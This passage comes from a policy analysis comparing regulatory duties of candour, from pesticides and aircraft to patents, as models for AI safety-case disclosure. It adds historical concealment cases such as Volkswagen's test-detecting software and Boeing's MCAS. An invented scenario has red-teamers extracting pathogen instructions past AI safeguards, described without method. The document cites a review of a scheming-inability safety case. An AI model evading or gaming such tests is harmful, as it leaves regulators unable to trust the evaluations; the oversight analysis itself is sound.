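The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) removes much of the signatory's discretion over what counts as adverse. Its rule, 40 CFR 158.34, lists types of safety study and, for each, the results that count as a warning sign. A cancer study meets the criteria if, for example, any group of treated animals has a statistically significant increase in any type of tumour over the control group. A study of birth defects also meets the criteria if malformations rise with the dose and the mothers show no significant poisoning at the same doses.

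With each listed study, the company submits a statement signed and dated by its authorised representative. The representative either states that they have applied the criteria and that the study "neither meets nor exceeds any of the applicable criteria", or lists the code numbers of the criteria that the study meets. The EPA's reviewers can then see which studies need attention before reading any of them.

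Fixed criteria produce false alarms. If a harmless pesticide goes through 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a significant result by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will trigger a flag. The EPA can tolerate this because a flag does not mean refusal, and the applicant can explain why the result is a fluke. But the applicant cannot privately decide that it was a fluke and sign the statement that the study met none of the criteria.

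The flagging statement applies only to studies that the applicant submits, so an applicant that leaves out two bad studies and correctly flags the other eight has signed nothing false. A separate rule, 40 CFR 152.50, requires applicants to provide any factual information they are aware of about unreasonable adverse effects that they would have to report if the product were already registered. After registration, federal pesticide law requires the company to submit such information whenever it has it, usually within 30 days under the EPA's rules. An applicant that knowingly breaks the law can face a fine of up to $50,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

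An AI regulator could copy the criteria more easily for some tests than others. "The attackers obtained usable instructions" is clear enough to be a criterion. A regulator would struggle to write one for an engineer's doubt about whether the test was hard enough, so it would still need a broader duty of candour for anything the criteria don't cover.

### Aircraft

The US Congress took a different approach in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which it passed after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The Act requires manufacturers to give the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) specified safety information about large passenger and cargo aircraft, known as transport category airplanes. The list includes:

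- how any system works, and how it can fail, if it can change the flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew
- any failure that the applicant expects or has concluded would have hazardous or catastrophic results
- any poor handling quality that meets the regulations only because software corrects it
- the safety assessments of these systems.

Manufacturers must supply this information even where the FAA has delegated certification work to the manufacturer's own staff. Otherwise, a company could satisfy a duty to tell the certifier by telling one of its own employees.

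A list is easier to enforce than a general duty to disclose whatever is material, since an FAA engineer can check whether the file covers each item. But a list is also bound to reflect the last disaster. The items on automatic systems closely fit the 737 MAX, and the next accident may have a cause that isn't on the list. The item on catastrophic failures is broader, but it covers only what the applicant "anticipates or has concluded", much as the nuclear duty covers only information that a company has identified as significant.

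The Act also requires manufacturers to disclose any newly discovered information, or change to a design or analysis, that would materially alter what they have already submitted. The FAA's implementing rule, *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, puts this duty into the agency's certification procedures. The Act does not require manufacturers to sign a statement that their disclosure is complete.

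A manufacturer that knowingly breaks these requirements faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is small compared with the gains from an early launch. The FAA would have to count at least 500 violations to reach the $500 million needed for deterrence in the earlier example. The Act also requires the FAA to revoke the airline transport pilot certificate of anyone who knowingly makes a false statement about the listed matters on a manufacturer's behalf. This threatens the career of a company pilot who deals with the regulator, but has no effect on a manager who does not fly.

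### Broadcasting

In American broadcasting, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) treats lack of candour as a reason to refuse a licence. Its rule 47 CFR 1.17 forbids intentionally omitting material information if the omission makes a factual statement incorrect or misleading. In a written statement, even an unintentional omission can break the rule if the writer had no reasonable basis for believing that the statement was correct and not misleading. Under 47 CFR 1.65, an applicant must keep a pending application accurate and complete, and must correct it within 30 days if it stops being so.

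The first rule would cover submitting only the eight favourable reports, because leaving out the two failures makes the evidence misleading. But it prohibits half-truths and creates no general duty to volunteer information on subjects the applicant has not mentioned. The second rule fills part of this gap while the application is pending.

RKO General, a broadcaster owned by General Tire, lost its Boston television licence for lack of candour. In 1980 the FCC refused to renew its licences in Boston, New York and Los Angeles, partly because of misconduct by General Tire and partly because RKO had not been frank with the FCC about a federal securities investigation of General Tire. A year later, in *RKO General v. FCC*, a federal appeals court rejected or questioned most of the FCC's reasons and sent the New York and Los Angeles cases back, but it upheld the Boston refusal solely because of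 RKO's lack of candour.

The court reasoned that the FCC licensed thousands of stations and had to rely heavily on what applicants told it, so applicants had an affirmative duty to supply the facts it needed. The court would not let them use "common-law pleading strategies of their own devise", in which a party admits only what its opponent can prove. An applicant for approval of a safety case could be tempted to defend itself in the same way. RKO lost a television station in a major city for its evasion, a far heavier sanction than VEPCO's $32,500 penalty.

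### Energy markets

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates American wholesale electricity and interstate gas and oil transport, tried to extend an existing duty of candour to almost everyone who dealt with it. The existing rule, 18 CFR 35.41(b), covers sellers permitted to charge market-based rates for electricity. When they communicate with FERC, or with the market monitors and grid operators it relies on, they must give accurate information and must not submit false or misleading information or omit material information (Jones Day, *FERC Proposes to Greatly Expand a Favorite Enforcement Tool*, 2022). A seller that makes an error has not broken the rule if it exercised due diligence to prevent it.

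Due diligence is a useful middle standard. Ignorance alone does not excuse a seller's omission, because the seller must have taken reasonable steps to find out. But the seller does not have to guarantee the contents of every file, as an applicant must under a strict rule. A candour attestation could use the same defence by having the signatory describe her search.

FERC's *Duty of Candor* (July 2022) would have applied similar wording to every entity that communicated with FERC, or with specified other organisations, on a matter within its jurisdiction. The change would have brought in pipeline companies, trade groups and private citizens. In answer to a dissenting commissioner, FERC (2022) explained that leaving material facts out of a communication could break the rule but saying nothing could not, so the proposal did not create a duty to volunteer information. A company could have been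 liable for sending eight favourable test reports and omitting two others, but not for sending none.

Critics objected to the proposal's breadth and its effect on speech. A group of Energy Trade Associations (2022) complained that it regulated individuals as well as sellers and covered any subject "related to" FERC's work. They also objected that it had no materiality or intent requirement, exposed speakers to large financial penalties, and treated due diligence only as a defence that the speaker had to raise. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal group that challenges the powers of federal agencies, pointed out in its *Comments Re Proposed Rulemaking Duty of Candor* (2022) that a speaker would be free from the risk of penalties only if FERC itself decided he had been diligent.

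The objection about materiality is only half right, because the proposal covered only material omissions, though it covered false statements whether or not they were material. The existing rule already offers due diligence only as an exception. The objection about breadth is more persuasive. A power company has lawyers who can document a search, but a farmer who wants to write to FERC about a pipeline across his land does not, and he may decide not to write.

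FERC withdrew the proposal on 20 November 2025. Steptoe's *Getting Candid About Candor* reports that Commissioner Danly had predicted that few regulated companies would file comments against a rule of candour. FERC received 36 comments, many of them from energy companies and their trade associations. FERC's *Duty of Candor* (2025) order states that the comments informed the decision but does not identify which ones were persuasive. FERC stressed that existing rules already prohibit untruthful, inaccurate or incomplete communications and that it would continue to enforce them. In FERC's announcement, its chairman, Laura Swett, described the withdrawal as part of closing "stale and unnecessary" proceedings.

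The withdrawal is weak evidence against a duty of candour for AI applicants. Most recorded objections were about the range of people and subjects the rule would have covered. They apply less to a company seeking approval for its own AI system, which has chosen to file and has the staff to check its filing. The objection that a regulator should not be the sole judge of diligence would still apply, though a right of appeal would partly address it.

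### Financial services

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has the broadest wording. Its Principle 11 requires a firm to deal with its regulators openly and cooperatively, and to disclose appropriately anything about itself "of which that regulator would reasonably expect notice". This applies even if the firm is not making an application and the regulator has not asked.

This test, like the North Anna test, depends on the regulator's reasonable expectations, so a firm cannot escape it by deciding that bad news is unimportant. Banks can work out what the FCA expects from guidance and past penalties. In 2010, for example, the FCA's predecessor fined Goldman Sachs International £17.5 million after the bank failed to tell it about an American investigation into the bank, an omission much like RKO's. AI developers would have no such guidance or penalties to consult at first, so the test's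 vagueness would be a problem for a new regulator.

Principle 11 does not require a signature for each disclosure, but a conduct rule places a matching duty on senior managers personally. The FCA can fine them or ban them from the industry for breaching it. Firms must report serious matters as soon as they become aware of them or have information reasonably suggesting they have occurred. Knowingly or recklessly misleading the regulator in an application for authorisation is a criminal offence.

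### The regimes compared

None of these regimes requires a named person to search the applicant's own records and then certify that the filing contains all adverse information. The European medicines form has the broadest signed statement, and the American class III device certificate has the clearest duty to search. The rules for company accounts come closer, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires American chief executives to certify both their reports and their internal controls. Patent law also has a well-developed duty of candour, but it is mainly useful here as a guide to what information is material and whose knowledge counts.

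| Regime | Who signs or owes the duty | What it covers | Knowledge standard | Updates | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Applicant signs, under oath for reactors | Filings and required records, complete in all material respects | Ignorance no excuse for filings; company's own recognition for new safety information | Two working days | Fines, loss of licence |
| EU medicines | Applicant's representative signs | All relevant information, favourable or not, including abandoned trials | No express limit to what the signatory knows | Promptly after approval | Loss of authorisation; fines of up to 5% of EU turnover for central approvals |
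| US medical devices | Responsible person at the company signs | No material fact omitted; for some class III devices, problems with the device type | Best of knowledge; reasonable search for class III | Incident reports after sale begins | Prosecution, suspended reviews |
| US pesticides | Authorised representative signs for each listed study | Whether the study meets fixed adverse criteria; separate duty for other adverse facts | Criteria applied to results; awareness for other facts | Usually 30 days after registration | Fines, prison for knowing violations |
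| US transport aircraft | Manufacturer; no prescribed statement | Listed safety-critical information | Partly what the applicant expects or has concluded | New information that materially alters the submission | Up to $1 million per knowing violation; loss of pilot certificate |
| US broadcasting | Applicant or other person making the statement | Omissions that make a statement misleading | Intent, or no reasonable basis for a written statement | 30 days while the application is pending | Loss of licence |
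| US wholesale electricity | Seller; no separate statement | Material omissions in communications | Due diligence | No separate deadline in the rule | Fines |
| UK financial services | Firm, with a matching duty on senior managers | Anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know | Awareness, or information that reasonably suggests a problem | Immediately for serious matters | Fines, bans for individuals |

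## What information must be disclosed, and whose knowledge counts?

A duty of candour usually covers only material information, and the regimes above define "material" differently. The differences matter most when an applicant has a bad result that it thinks it can explain away, since all the definitions would cover an obvious disaster.

Suppose the developer in the invented example ran a pilot before its ten red-team exercises, and the attackers got the pathogen instructions within an hour. A week later, an engineer examined the test server and concluded that the filter meant to block such answers had been off during the pilot. The team labelled the pilot faulty, repaired the server and started the ten exercises. The developer now has to decide whether to mention the pilot in its filing.

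### One faulty pilot under four tests

Under a but-for test, information is material only if the regulator would have decided differently had she known it. If the engineer is right that the filter was off, the pilot reveals nothing about the safeguards and the developer may leave it out. If he is wrong, the attackers found a way past the safeguards and the developer must disclose it. The duty to disclose therefore depends on whether the developer's explanation is correct, and nobody outside the company can check an explanation for a test they have never heard of. A but-for test also handles small doubts badly, because ten doubts might each leave the decision unchanged even though a regulator who saw all ten together would refuse.

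Under the reasonable-official test that the NRC applied to VEPCO, the pilot is almost certainly material. A reviewer would want to know that a test went badly and that the developer discarded it after seeing the result, even if the server log quickly resolved her concerns. The drawback is that applicants have to guess what a reviewer would want, and nervous applicants will disclose everything to be safe.

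European medicines law has a broader test that requires the applicant to submit all information relevant to the evaluation. The pilot is clearly relevant, but so are the server log, the emails about the repair and the minutes of the meeting that discussed them, and an applicant judging by relevance alone would have no good reason to stop there.

If a rule lists criteria for what must be disclosed, as the EPA's does for pesticide studies, whether it covers the pilot depends on how the criteria are worded. "Any exercise in which attackers obtained usable instructions" would cover it, but "any valid exercise" would let the developer leave it out by deciding it was invalid.

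The reasonable-official test suits a safety case better than a but-for test. Reading a sound explanation takes a reviewer only a few minutes, but she may approve a dangerous system if the developer never shows her an unsound one. The developer may well be right about its pilot, since software tests often fail for dull reasons, and a regulator who treated every broken run as a sign of danger would learn very little. But if the filter could be off for a week without anyone noticing, the regulator should ask how the developer knows that it ran with the right settings in the other ten exercises.

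### The American patent experiment

American patent law has the longest experience with these questions. An inventor can patent only something new and not obvious, and an examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) judges this by comparing the invention with the "prior art", meaning earlier patents, publications and products. The applicant may know of prior art that the examiner has not found. The USPTO adopted its candour rule, Rule 56, in 1949 to deal with fraud, and has revised it several times.

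The current text of the eCFR's *Duty to disclose information material to patentability* covers information that would compel the examiner to reject a claim if she considered it before hearing the applicant's reply, and information that contradicts a position the applicant takes in arguing for the patent. Applicants need not submit anything that merely repeats what is already on file. Under a rule like this, the developer would have to disclose the pilot, because the result contradicts the developer's claim that the safeguards work and the explanation about the filter would come too late to be considered.

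Rule 56 has had force mainly because competitors enforce it. A company sued for infringing a patent can defend itself by alleging "inequitable conduct", meaning that the patentee deceived the USPTO. If this defence succeeds, the whole patent becomes unenforceable, even if the deception concerned only one claim, and related patents may too. A company facing a large infringement claim will therefore pay lawyers to search the patentee's files for an omission, whereas applicants with safety cases have no such opponent.

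In the 1980s the courts made the defence easier to prove, to encourage full disclosure. They adopted a version of the reasonable-official test, under which information was material if a "reasonable examiner" would consider it important. Some decisions accepted negligence as proof of intent to deceive, and courts could make up for weak evidence of intent with strong evidence of materiality, or the reverse.

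*Therasense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson and Company* (2011) describes what followed. In that decision, the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, cited an estimate that defendants alleged inequitable conduct in 80% of infringement cases. Lawyers who feared the accusation overwhelmed examiners with references. One applicant submitted 900 without indicating which were most relevant. In 1988 the court had tried requiring stronger proof of intent, but the accusations and excess disclosure continued.

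The omission in *Therasense* looks bad on almost any test. Abbott had spent 13 years trying to patent a disposable strip for measuring glucose in blood. Examiners repeatedly rejected the application because of an earlier Abbott patent, which said that a protective membrane was used on the sensor "optionally, but preferably" with live blood. In 1997 Abbott argued that its new strip was different because it needed no membrane, and its research director declared that experts would not have understood the earlier patent to make the membrane optional. However, Abbott's European lawyers had already filed briefs telling the European Patent Office that the same wording was "unequivocally clear" and that the membrane was optional. Abbott did not show the American examiner those briefs.

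The Federal Circuit set aside a trial judge's finding that the patent was unenforceable and tightened the law. A court must now ask whether the USPTO would have allowed the claim had it known of the omitted information. It must also find that the applicant knew of the information, knew that it was material and deliberately withheld it. If an innocent explanation is equally plausible, the defence fails. The Federal Circuit sent the case back for the trial judge to apply this test to the European briefs.

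The majority criticised Rule 56 because it counts information as material even if the applicant could later explain it to the examiner's satisfaction. The faulty pilot is in exactly this position. The criticism is fair where the penalty is the loss of a whole family of patents, but it is weaker as an argument about what an applicant should tell a safety regulator. According to Noonan (2011), the four dissenting judges disagreed with the majority about inequitable conduct only on materiality, where they would have kept the USPTO's own definition.

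The majority made an exception for "affirmative egregious misconduct" by a patentee, such as filing an unmistakably false affidavit. The court treats such misconduct as material without asking whether it changed the decision. By the same reasoning, a regulator could treat a false statement that nothing was left out more severely than the omission itself. But the court added that failing to mention a reference in an affidavit is not misconduct of this kind, so a certificate would have to say expressly that the disclosure is complete.

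The USPTO proposed adopting the court's but-for test in 2016. Its *Duty of Disclosure* (2022), a chapter of the USPTO's manual for examiners, states that the USPTO had not finalised the change and warns applicants that the USPTO and the courts may judge materiality differently. Rule 56 still had its older definition in June 2026. The courts have also kept their test, and Mondaq's *What U.S. Patent Holders Need To Know About Inequitable Conduct Right Now* lists but-for materiality and specific intent as the two things a defendant must prove.

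Applicants kept submitting long lists of references after *Therasense*. Sterne Kessler's *New Information Disclosure Statement Fees Apply to Reexamination and Reissue* reports 2024 USPTO data showing that 13% of disclosure statements listed more than 50 items. Large statements cost the USPTO about $10 million a year. Since January 2025 it has charged applicants who submit more than 50 references in total. The fee starts at $200, rises to $500, and reaches $800 for more than 200 references, according to Sterne Kessler's *USPTO Establishes New Fees for More Than Fifty Cumulative IDS References*.

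These fees are probably too small to change much. If a patent is worth $10 million and leaving out one doubtful reference carries a 0.01% chance of losing it, listing the reference is worth $1,000 to the applicant. The top fee works out at less than $4 a reference. *6 Ways Biotechs Can Manage Double Patenting Rejection Risk* (Kim and Dudley, 2026) suggests that a recent ruling may also push applicants to list more.

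An applicant can disclose a great deal and still hold back an important document. Duane Morris' *Explicit Apprehension Of Prior Art Reference Disclosure Does Not Support Finding* (2026) describes *Global Tubing v. Tenaris*, a case about a patent on steel tubing. Tenaris sent the USPTO hundreds of documents but left out a set describing how an existing product was made, reasoning that a paper it had submitted disclosed materially the same information. In February 2026 the Federal Circuit held that even explicit apprehension about disclosing a reference did not justify finding inequitable conduct without a trial. An AI developer could similarly report one successful attack and omit nine others under the exemption for repetitive information.

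Disclosure may also have had little effect on patent examiners. *Do applicant patent citations matter?* (Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat, 2013) followed more than a thousand applications and found that examiners rarely used prior art submitted by applicants to reject claims, relying almost exclusively on prior art they had found themselves. A working-paper version (Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat, 2010) said more bluntly that examiners "effectively ignore almost all" of what applicants submitted. In Managing IP's *Examiners' union criticises Lemley study*, the union's president, Robert Budens, called the researchers biased and said they should have asked whether the examiners' own references were at least as good as the applicants'.

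Budens has a point, since an examiner with a better reference has no reason to cite a worse one. The study also could not easily detect claims that applicants narrowed before filing because they knew what they would have to disclose. Its result may not carry over to AI, because prior art is mostly public and an examiner can search for it, while a regulator cannot search for a red-team report that exists only on the developer's server. The evidence about over-disclosure carries over better. If an AI regulator combines a vague test with a ruinous penalty, it should expect developers to submit so many test reports that the important one is hard to find.

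Patent examiners can also demand information that is reasonably necessary to the examination, even if it is not material and so falls outside the applicant's duty to volunteer. The USPTO describes this separate rule in *Duties of Disclosure and Reasonable Inquiry During Examination, Reexamination, and Reissue* (2022). An AI regulator with a similar power could ask for every pilot without defining materiality so broadly that applicants would volunteer everything else too.

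### Turning "could undermine" into a list

The phrase "could undermine the submission" is hard to apply because it does not specify what the information would undermine. Safety-case engineers have a more exact concept, the defeater, which is a specific doubt that, if true, would break a step in a safety argument. Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building and examining such arguments, relies heavily on finding and answering defeaters. It aims for "indefeasible" confidence, which *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) explains as meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion.

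A defeater can attack a safety argument in three places:

- It can attack the claim by giving a reason to think it false. The two successful red-team exercises do this to the claim that the safeguards stop attackers.
- It can attack the evidence by giving a reason to distrust it. If the filter was stricter on the test server than in the product, the eight good results are not results about the product.
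- It can attack the inference from the evidence to the claim. The eight results may be perfectly accurate, but if the attackers tried only methods that the safeguards were built to stop, they reveal little about other methods.

Applicants can easily overlook doubts about evidence and inference, because such doubts do not show that the system is dangerous. For example, an engineer might write a memo arguing that the exercises were too easy, without reporting any bad result. A manager who asks "did we find anything wrong with the model?" can honestly answer no and leave the memo out, even though the safety case may have no remaining support if the engineer is right.

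A register of defeaters would list each known doubt against the step it attacks, with what the developer did about it. In the invented example, part of the register might look like this:

| Step in the argument | Doubt | What it attacks | Developer's response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguards stop users extracting pathogen instructions | Attackers succeeded in two of ten exercises | Claim | Developer is repairing the safeguards | Open |
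| The exercises tested the safeguards as released | The filter was off during the pilot | Evidence | Engineer compared the server's settings with the product's for all ten exercises | Closed, logs attached |
| Safeguards that held in the exercises will hold against real users | An engineer's memo calls the exercises too easy | Inference | None | Open |

With a register, the signatory can certify that it contains every doubt that staff or contractors have recorded about any step, which is more definite than certifying that nothing exists that could undermine the case. If a reviewer later finds the engineer's memo, she only has to check whether it is in the register. If it isn't, the statement is false, and the developer cannot argue in its defence that the memo was unimportant. The engineer can also check, and is the person most likely to notice that the memo is missing.

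With the register, there would also be little need to argue about whether the faulty pilot is material. The developer can record the doubt, mark it as resolved and attach the logs, which costs less than a legal opinion on whether a reasonable official would want to know about it.

Outside reviewers can draw up their own list of defeaters. In the external review of Google DeepMind's safety case, two reviewers examined every element of the argument and attached defeaters to the steps they doubted. A regulator could compare such a list with the developer's register to see which doubts the developer had never considered.

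A register can fill up with trivia, as patent files did. However, a reviewer with 900 entries could start with the open doubts about the steps on which the conclusion most depends, whereas a patent examiner with 900 references had no such guide. A more serious problem is that staff may stop writing doubts down if a regulator will read each one. The developer could also close entries on weak grounds, though the reviewer could see and judge those grounds.

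### What the signatory has to know

In patent law, Rule 56 requires the inventors, the lawyers who prepare the application and anyone else substantively involved in it who is associated with the applicant to disclose what they personally know to be material. The USPTO (2021) explains that a person must know the information is material, not merely that it exists. The person who wrote off the pilot as a server fault would therefore have no duty to mention it if he sincerely thought it unimportant. Similarly, the nuclear rule applies only once a company has identified information as significant.

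*Therasense* illustrates how a company could exploit an actual-knowledge standard. Abbott held the European briefs, since its own lawyers had written them. But the Federal Circuit told the trial court to decide whether the research director or the American patent lawyer knew of the briefs, knew that they were material and decided to withhold them. If neither man had known of them, Abbott could have told two patent offices opposite things without anyone committing inequitable conduct.

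US patent law does limit deliberate ignorance. The USPTO's *Sources of Information under 37 CFR 1.56* (2022) quotes a 2001 Federal Circuit decision that a person who has notice of apparently material information cannot ignore it to avoid the duty to disclose. The USPTO's 2022 notice applies this to how a company is organised. For example, the USPTO considers it a breach of candour for a drug company to wall off its patent lawyers from the lawyers seeking FDA approval, so that material information never reaches the patent lawyers. An AI developer would do something similar if it kept the people writing its safety case away from its red team.

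Patent law also has a reasonable-inquiry standard. Anyone who submits a paper to the USPTO certifies its factual claims to the best of their "knowledge, information and belief, formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". According to the USPTO, the inquiry may include reading what the company has sent to other agencies. Senators had complained that some drug companies told the FDA that a product was the same as an existing one while telling the USPTO that it was new. If someone fails to inquire when the circumstances call for it, the USPTO can strike the paper, give it less weight, end the proceedings or refer a practitioner for discipline.

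A reasonable inquiry by an AI developer would at least include asking the red team, its contractors and the people who handle incidents, and reading what the company has told others about the same model. A developer should not assure a regulator that its model cannot help with virology while telling investors that the model works at expert level. However, a duty to inquire into the company's own files does not require anyone to create new information, and American patent applicants do not have to search for prior art.

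Even a diligent signatory can miss information when nobody in the company holds all of it. Suppose a contractor knows that an attack succeeded, but thinks it used an old version of the safeguards. A software engineer knows that the version never changed, but has not heard of the attack. The author of the safety case knows neither fact. All three could answer the signatory's questions honestly, and she would still sign a false statement. Under an actual-knowledge standard, nobody has done wrong. Under a reasonable-inquiry standard, the result depends on whether she should have asked the contractor which version it attacked.

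A regulator can hold the company responsible for all the information it has, as the NRC does with information in filings, which gives the company a reason to connect its records. A careful person might refuse to sign an attestation on those terms, so the signatory could be responsible only for her own search.

### A sincere applicant that had not looked

No knowledge standard helps if nobody looked for the information. In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. The Nimrod Review (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably ignited on a hot-air duct, a danger that a competent safety case should have dealt with. The people involved widely assumed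 that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

The Review found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and had let its customer believe that the work was complete. A candour attestation might have exposed that, and a register of open hazards should have. Neither would have corrected the assumption that the aircraft was safe. An official who believed the aircraft was safe had no adverse information to withhold and could have signed in good faith.

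Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Someone whose task is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and give too little weight to evidence that it isn't. Leveson thought engineers should instead set out to find how a system could be unsafe.

Searching for defeaters partly answers her, because it makes looking for faults part of writing the case. But a team that believes in its system may search half-heartedly, so its register may be short only because the team didn't look hard enough. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case also cite confirmation bias and conflicted incentives as reasons for outside review.

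An attestation could at least show whether anyone had looked for flaws. For each main step in the argument, the signatory could state who tried to disprove it, how long they spent and what they found. An official who sincerely believed the Nimrod was safe could have certified that nothing was missing from the file, but would have struggled to name anyone who had tried to show that the aircraft could catch fire.

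## How has withheld information come to light in past cases?

The Nimrod safety case failed mainly because nobody had looked for the danger. In the six cases below, somebody inside a company did know something that mattered to a regulator or a customer and that stayed hidden for years. Courts, government agencies and a public inquiry have documented all six.

These cases can show how people outside a company have found out what it knew, and whether its signed statements helped them prove it. They cannot show how often applicants withhold information or how likely they are to be caught, because they include only omissions that somebody found, usually after serious harm. Six discovered cases imply another 54 that stayed hidden if one omission in ten comes to light, as in the earlier deterrence example, but only six more if half do.

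### A laboratory that faked its results

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), in Northbrook, Illinois, tested drugs, pesticides and other chemicals on animals for the companies that sold them. According to Rosner and Markowitz, in *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It*, IBT ran about 22,000 toxicology studies and did between 35% and 40% of all the tests in private American laboratories. Manufacturers used its reports as evidence that their products were safe.

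In April 1976 an aide to Adrian Gross, an investigator at the FDA, pulled out an IBT study of naproxen, a painkiller made by Syntex, a company that a whistleblower had recently exposed. IBT had supposedly given the drug to rats for 22 months, but Gross thought the results looked unrealistic. Inspectors examined the study, and Gross and a colleague wrote up the findings. By January 1977 the FDA had given notice that it might withdraw naproxen's approval, according to a U.S. Senate hearing record. From late 1979, pathologists in the United States, Canada and Sweden audited IBT's other studies.

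A grand jury indicted IBT's president, its manager of toxicology and two other officials for false statements, mail fraud and wire fraud (the indictment is in the online archive ToxicDocs). In October 1983, more than seven years after Gross first read the naproxen study, a jury convicted three former officials of mail fraud and two of them also of making false statements to the government. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reports that other laboratories later tested the products and found them safe, but a faked study could not have revealed a danger if there had been one.

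The IBT case matters for attestations because the applicant and the laboratory were different companies. The Amicus Journal (1983) reported that prosecutors hoped to show that chemical company executives had known of the fraudulent research and encouraged it. An executive who knew could not have honestly certified that nothing was missing, but a client whom IBT had deceived could have. So when an outside laboratory does the research, the regulator also needs a statement from the laboratory.

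### Reports that DuPont and GlaxoSmithKline did not send

DuPont had used the chemical C8, also called PFOA, in connection with Teflon products since 1951, according to EPA (2013). American law requires chemical companies to tell the EPA about information that suggests a substantial risk to health or the environment. In 1981 DuPont transferred women away from the areas where it used C8 and advised them to see a doctor before trying to have a child, but it did not report this to the EPA. The EPA also alleged that DuPont learned in the mid-1980s that C8 had contaminated the water supply of 30,000 people in the Ohio River valley and did not report that.

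These details come from the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*. In the article, Granta Nakayama, the EPA's head of enforcement, explained that the 1981 information mattered because it was the first and only information the agency could have had about how C8 might pass to children. The EPA alleged that DuPont was still failing to disclose information in 2004, after the agency had charged it with four violations.

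People living near a DuPont plant in West Virginia sued the company over polluted water, and their lawyer, Rob Bilott, obtained internal documents. Whoever uploaded the public copy of the EPA's settlement memo described the fine as based partly on "secret docs" that Bilott had provided. That description is weak evidence of how much the EPA relied on him, but it fits the timing, since the EPA did not charge DuPont until about two decades after the first omission.

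In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million in penalties and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects (Nakayama, 2005, *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order*). DuPont conceded no facts, and a spokesperson said the company had interpreted the reporting requirements differently from the EPA. The settlement of the residents' lawsuit included medical monitoring that could cost DuPont up to $235 million, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *DuPont fined $16.5 million by the EPA*. That maximum is about 14 times what the company agreed to pay and spend under the EPA settlement.

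GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) also broke a duty to report. Between 2001 and 2007 it failed to give the FDA safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia, including data from two studies of the drug's effects on the heart and circulation, according to Medical Xpress (2012). Doctors were prescribing the drug throughout. Since 2007 the FDA has added warnings about heart failure and heart attacks to the label.

In 2012 GSK agreed to plead guilty to one count of failing to report the Avandia data and two counts of selling misbranded antidepressants. The US Justice Department put the total settlement at $3 billion, including a criminal fine of $956.8 million. Most of the settlement concerned other conduct, such as promoting drugs for unapproved uses and paying kickbacks to doctors, so the total overstates the penalty for withholding data. The criminal charges were misdemeanours, as BioCentury's *GSK finalizes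 $3B settlement for federal probes* (2012) notes. The plea establishes what GSK failed to report, but not who first noticed the omission.

### Cars that passed every official test

A manufacturer cannot sell a new car in the United States without a certificate of conformity from the EPA. To get one, it must show that representative test vehicles meet emission standards. The EPA explains that the certificate covers only cars that match the design described in the application in all material respects.

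Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected when a car was undergoing the official test, and switched off or weakened some of the emission controls on the road. The company did not mention this in its applications, and it sold about 590,000 of these cars from about 2009. Nitrogen oxide emissions from models with 3.0-litre engines reached about nine times the legal standard, according to the Congressional Research Service (2016).

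An official who repeated the standard test would have got the same clean result as VW, because VW had designed its software to produce that result. Researchers at West Virginia University, under a contract with the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, exposed the difference between test and road emissions by measuring cars on the road, without access to VW's files. VW learned of their results in March 2014, according to Automotive Fleet. When regulators confronted VW about the software, it at first denied using any. It admitted doing so in 2015, more than a year after learning of the study. The EPA then refused to certify VW's 2016 diesels, which halted their sale.

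VW pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiracy, to obstruction of justice for destroying documents, and to importing cars using false statements about their emissions. It paid $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil ones, and a grand jury indicted six of its executives and employees (Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*). On top of these penalties, VW had to repair or buy back the cars.

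### A change that Boeing disclosed to the wrong office

Boeing wanted pilots of its older 737s to be able to switch to the 737 MAX after a few hours of training on a computer or tablet. If the FAA required time in a full-flight simulator, airlines would pay more for training and have less reason to buy the aircraft. One FAA group judged whether the MAX met airworthiness standards, and a separate one, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much training pilots needed.

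Boeing admitted the following events in a statement of facts attached to its 2021 agreement with the Justice Department. In June 2015 Boeing employees told the training group that MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down, could activate only in a sharp, high-speed turn that no normal passenger flight would make. Boeing later extended MCAS from speeds of Mach 0.6–0.8 to Mach 0.2–0.8, which covers nearly all of a flight, including the periods around take-off and landing. It told the airworthiness group about the change but not the training group, which provisionally accepted computer-based training in August 2016.

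In November 2016 the 737 MAX's chief technical pilot noticed in a simulator that MCAS was operating at low speed. He messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them. Both men now knew that the training group had based its decision on wrong information, and neither corrected it. The chief technical pilot twice asked the FAA to delete MCAS from its draft training report, saying the system operated outside normal flight. The FAA published the report without it in July 2017, so US airlines' manuals didn't mention MCAS.

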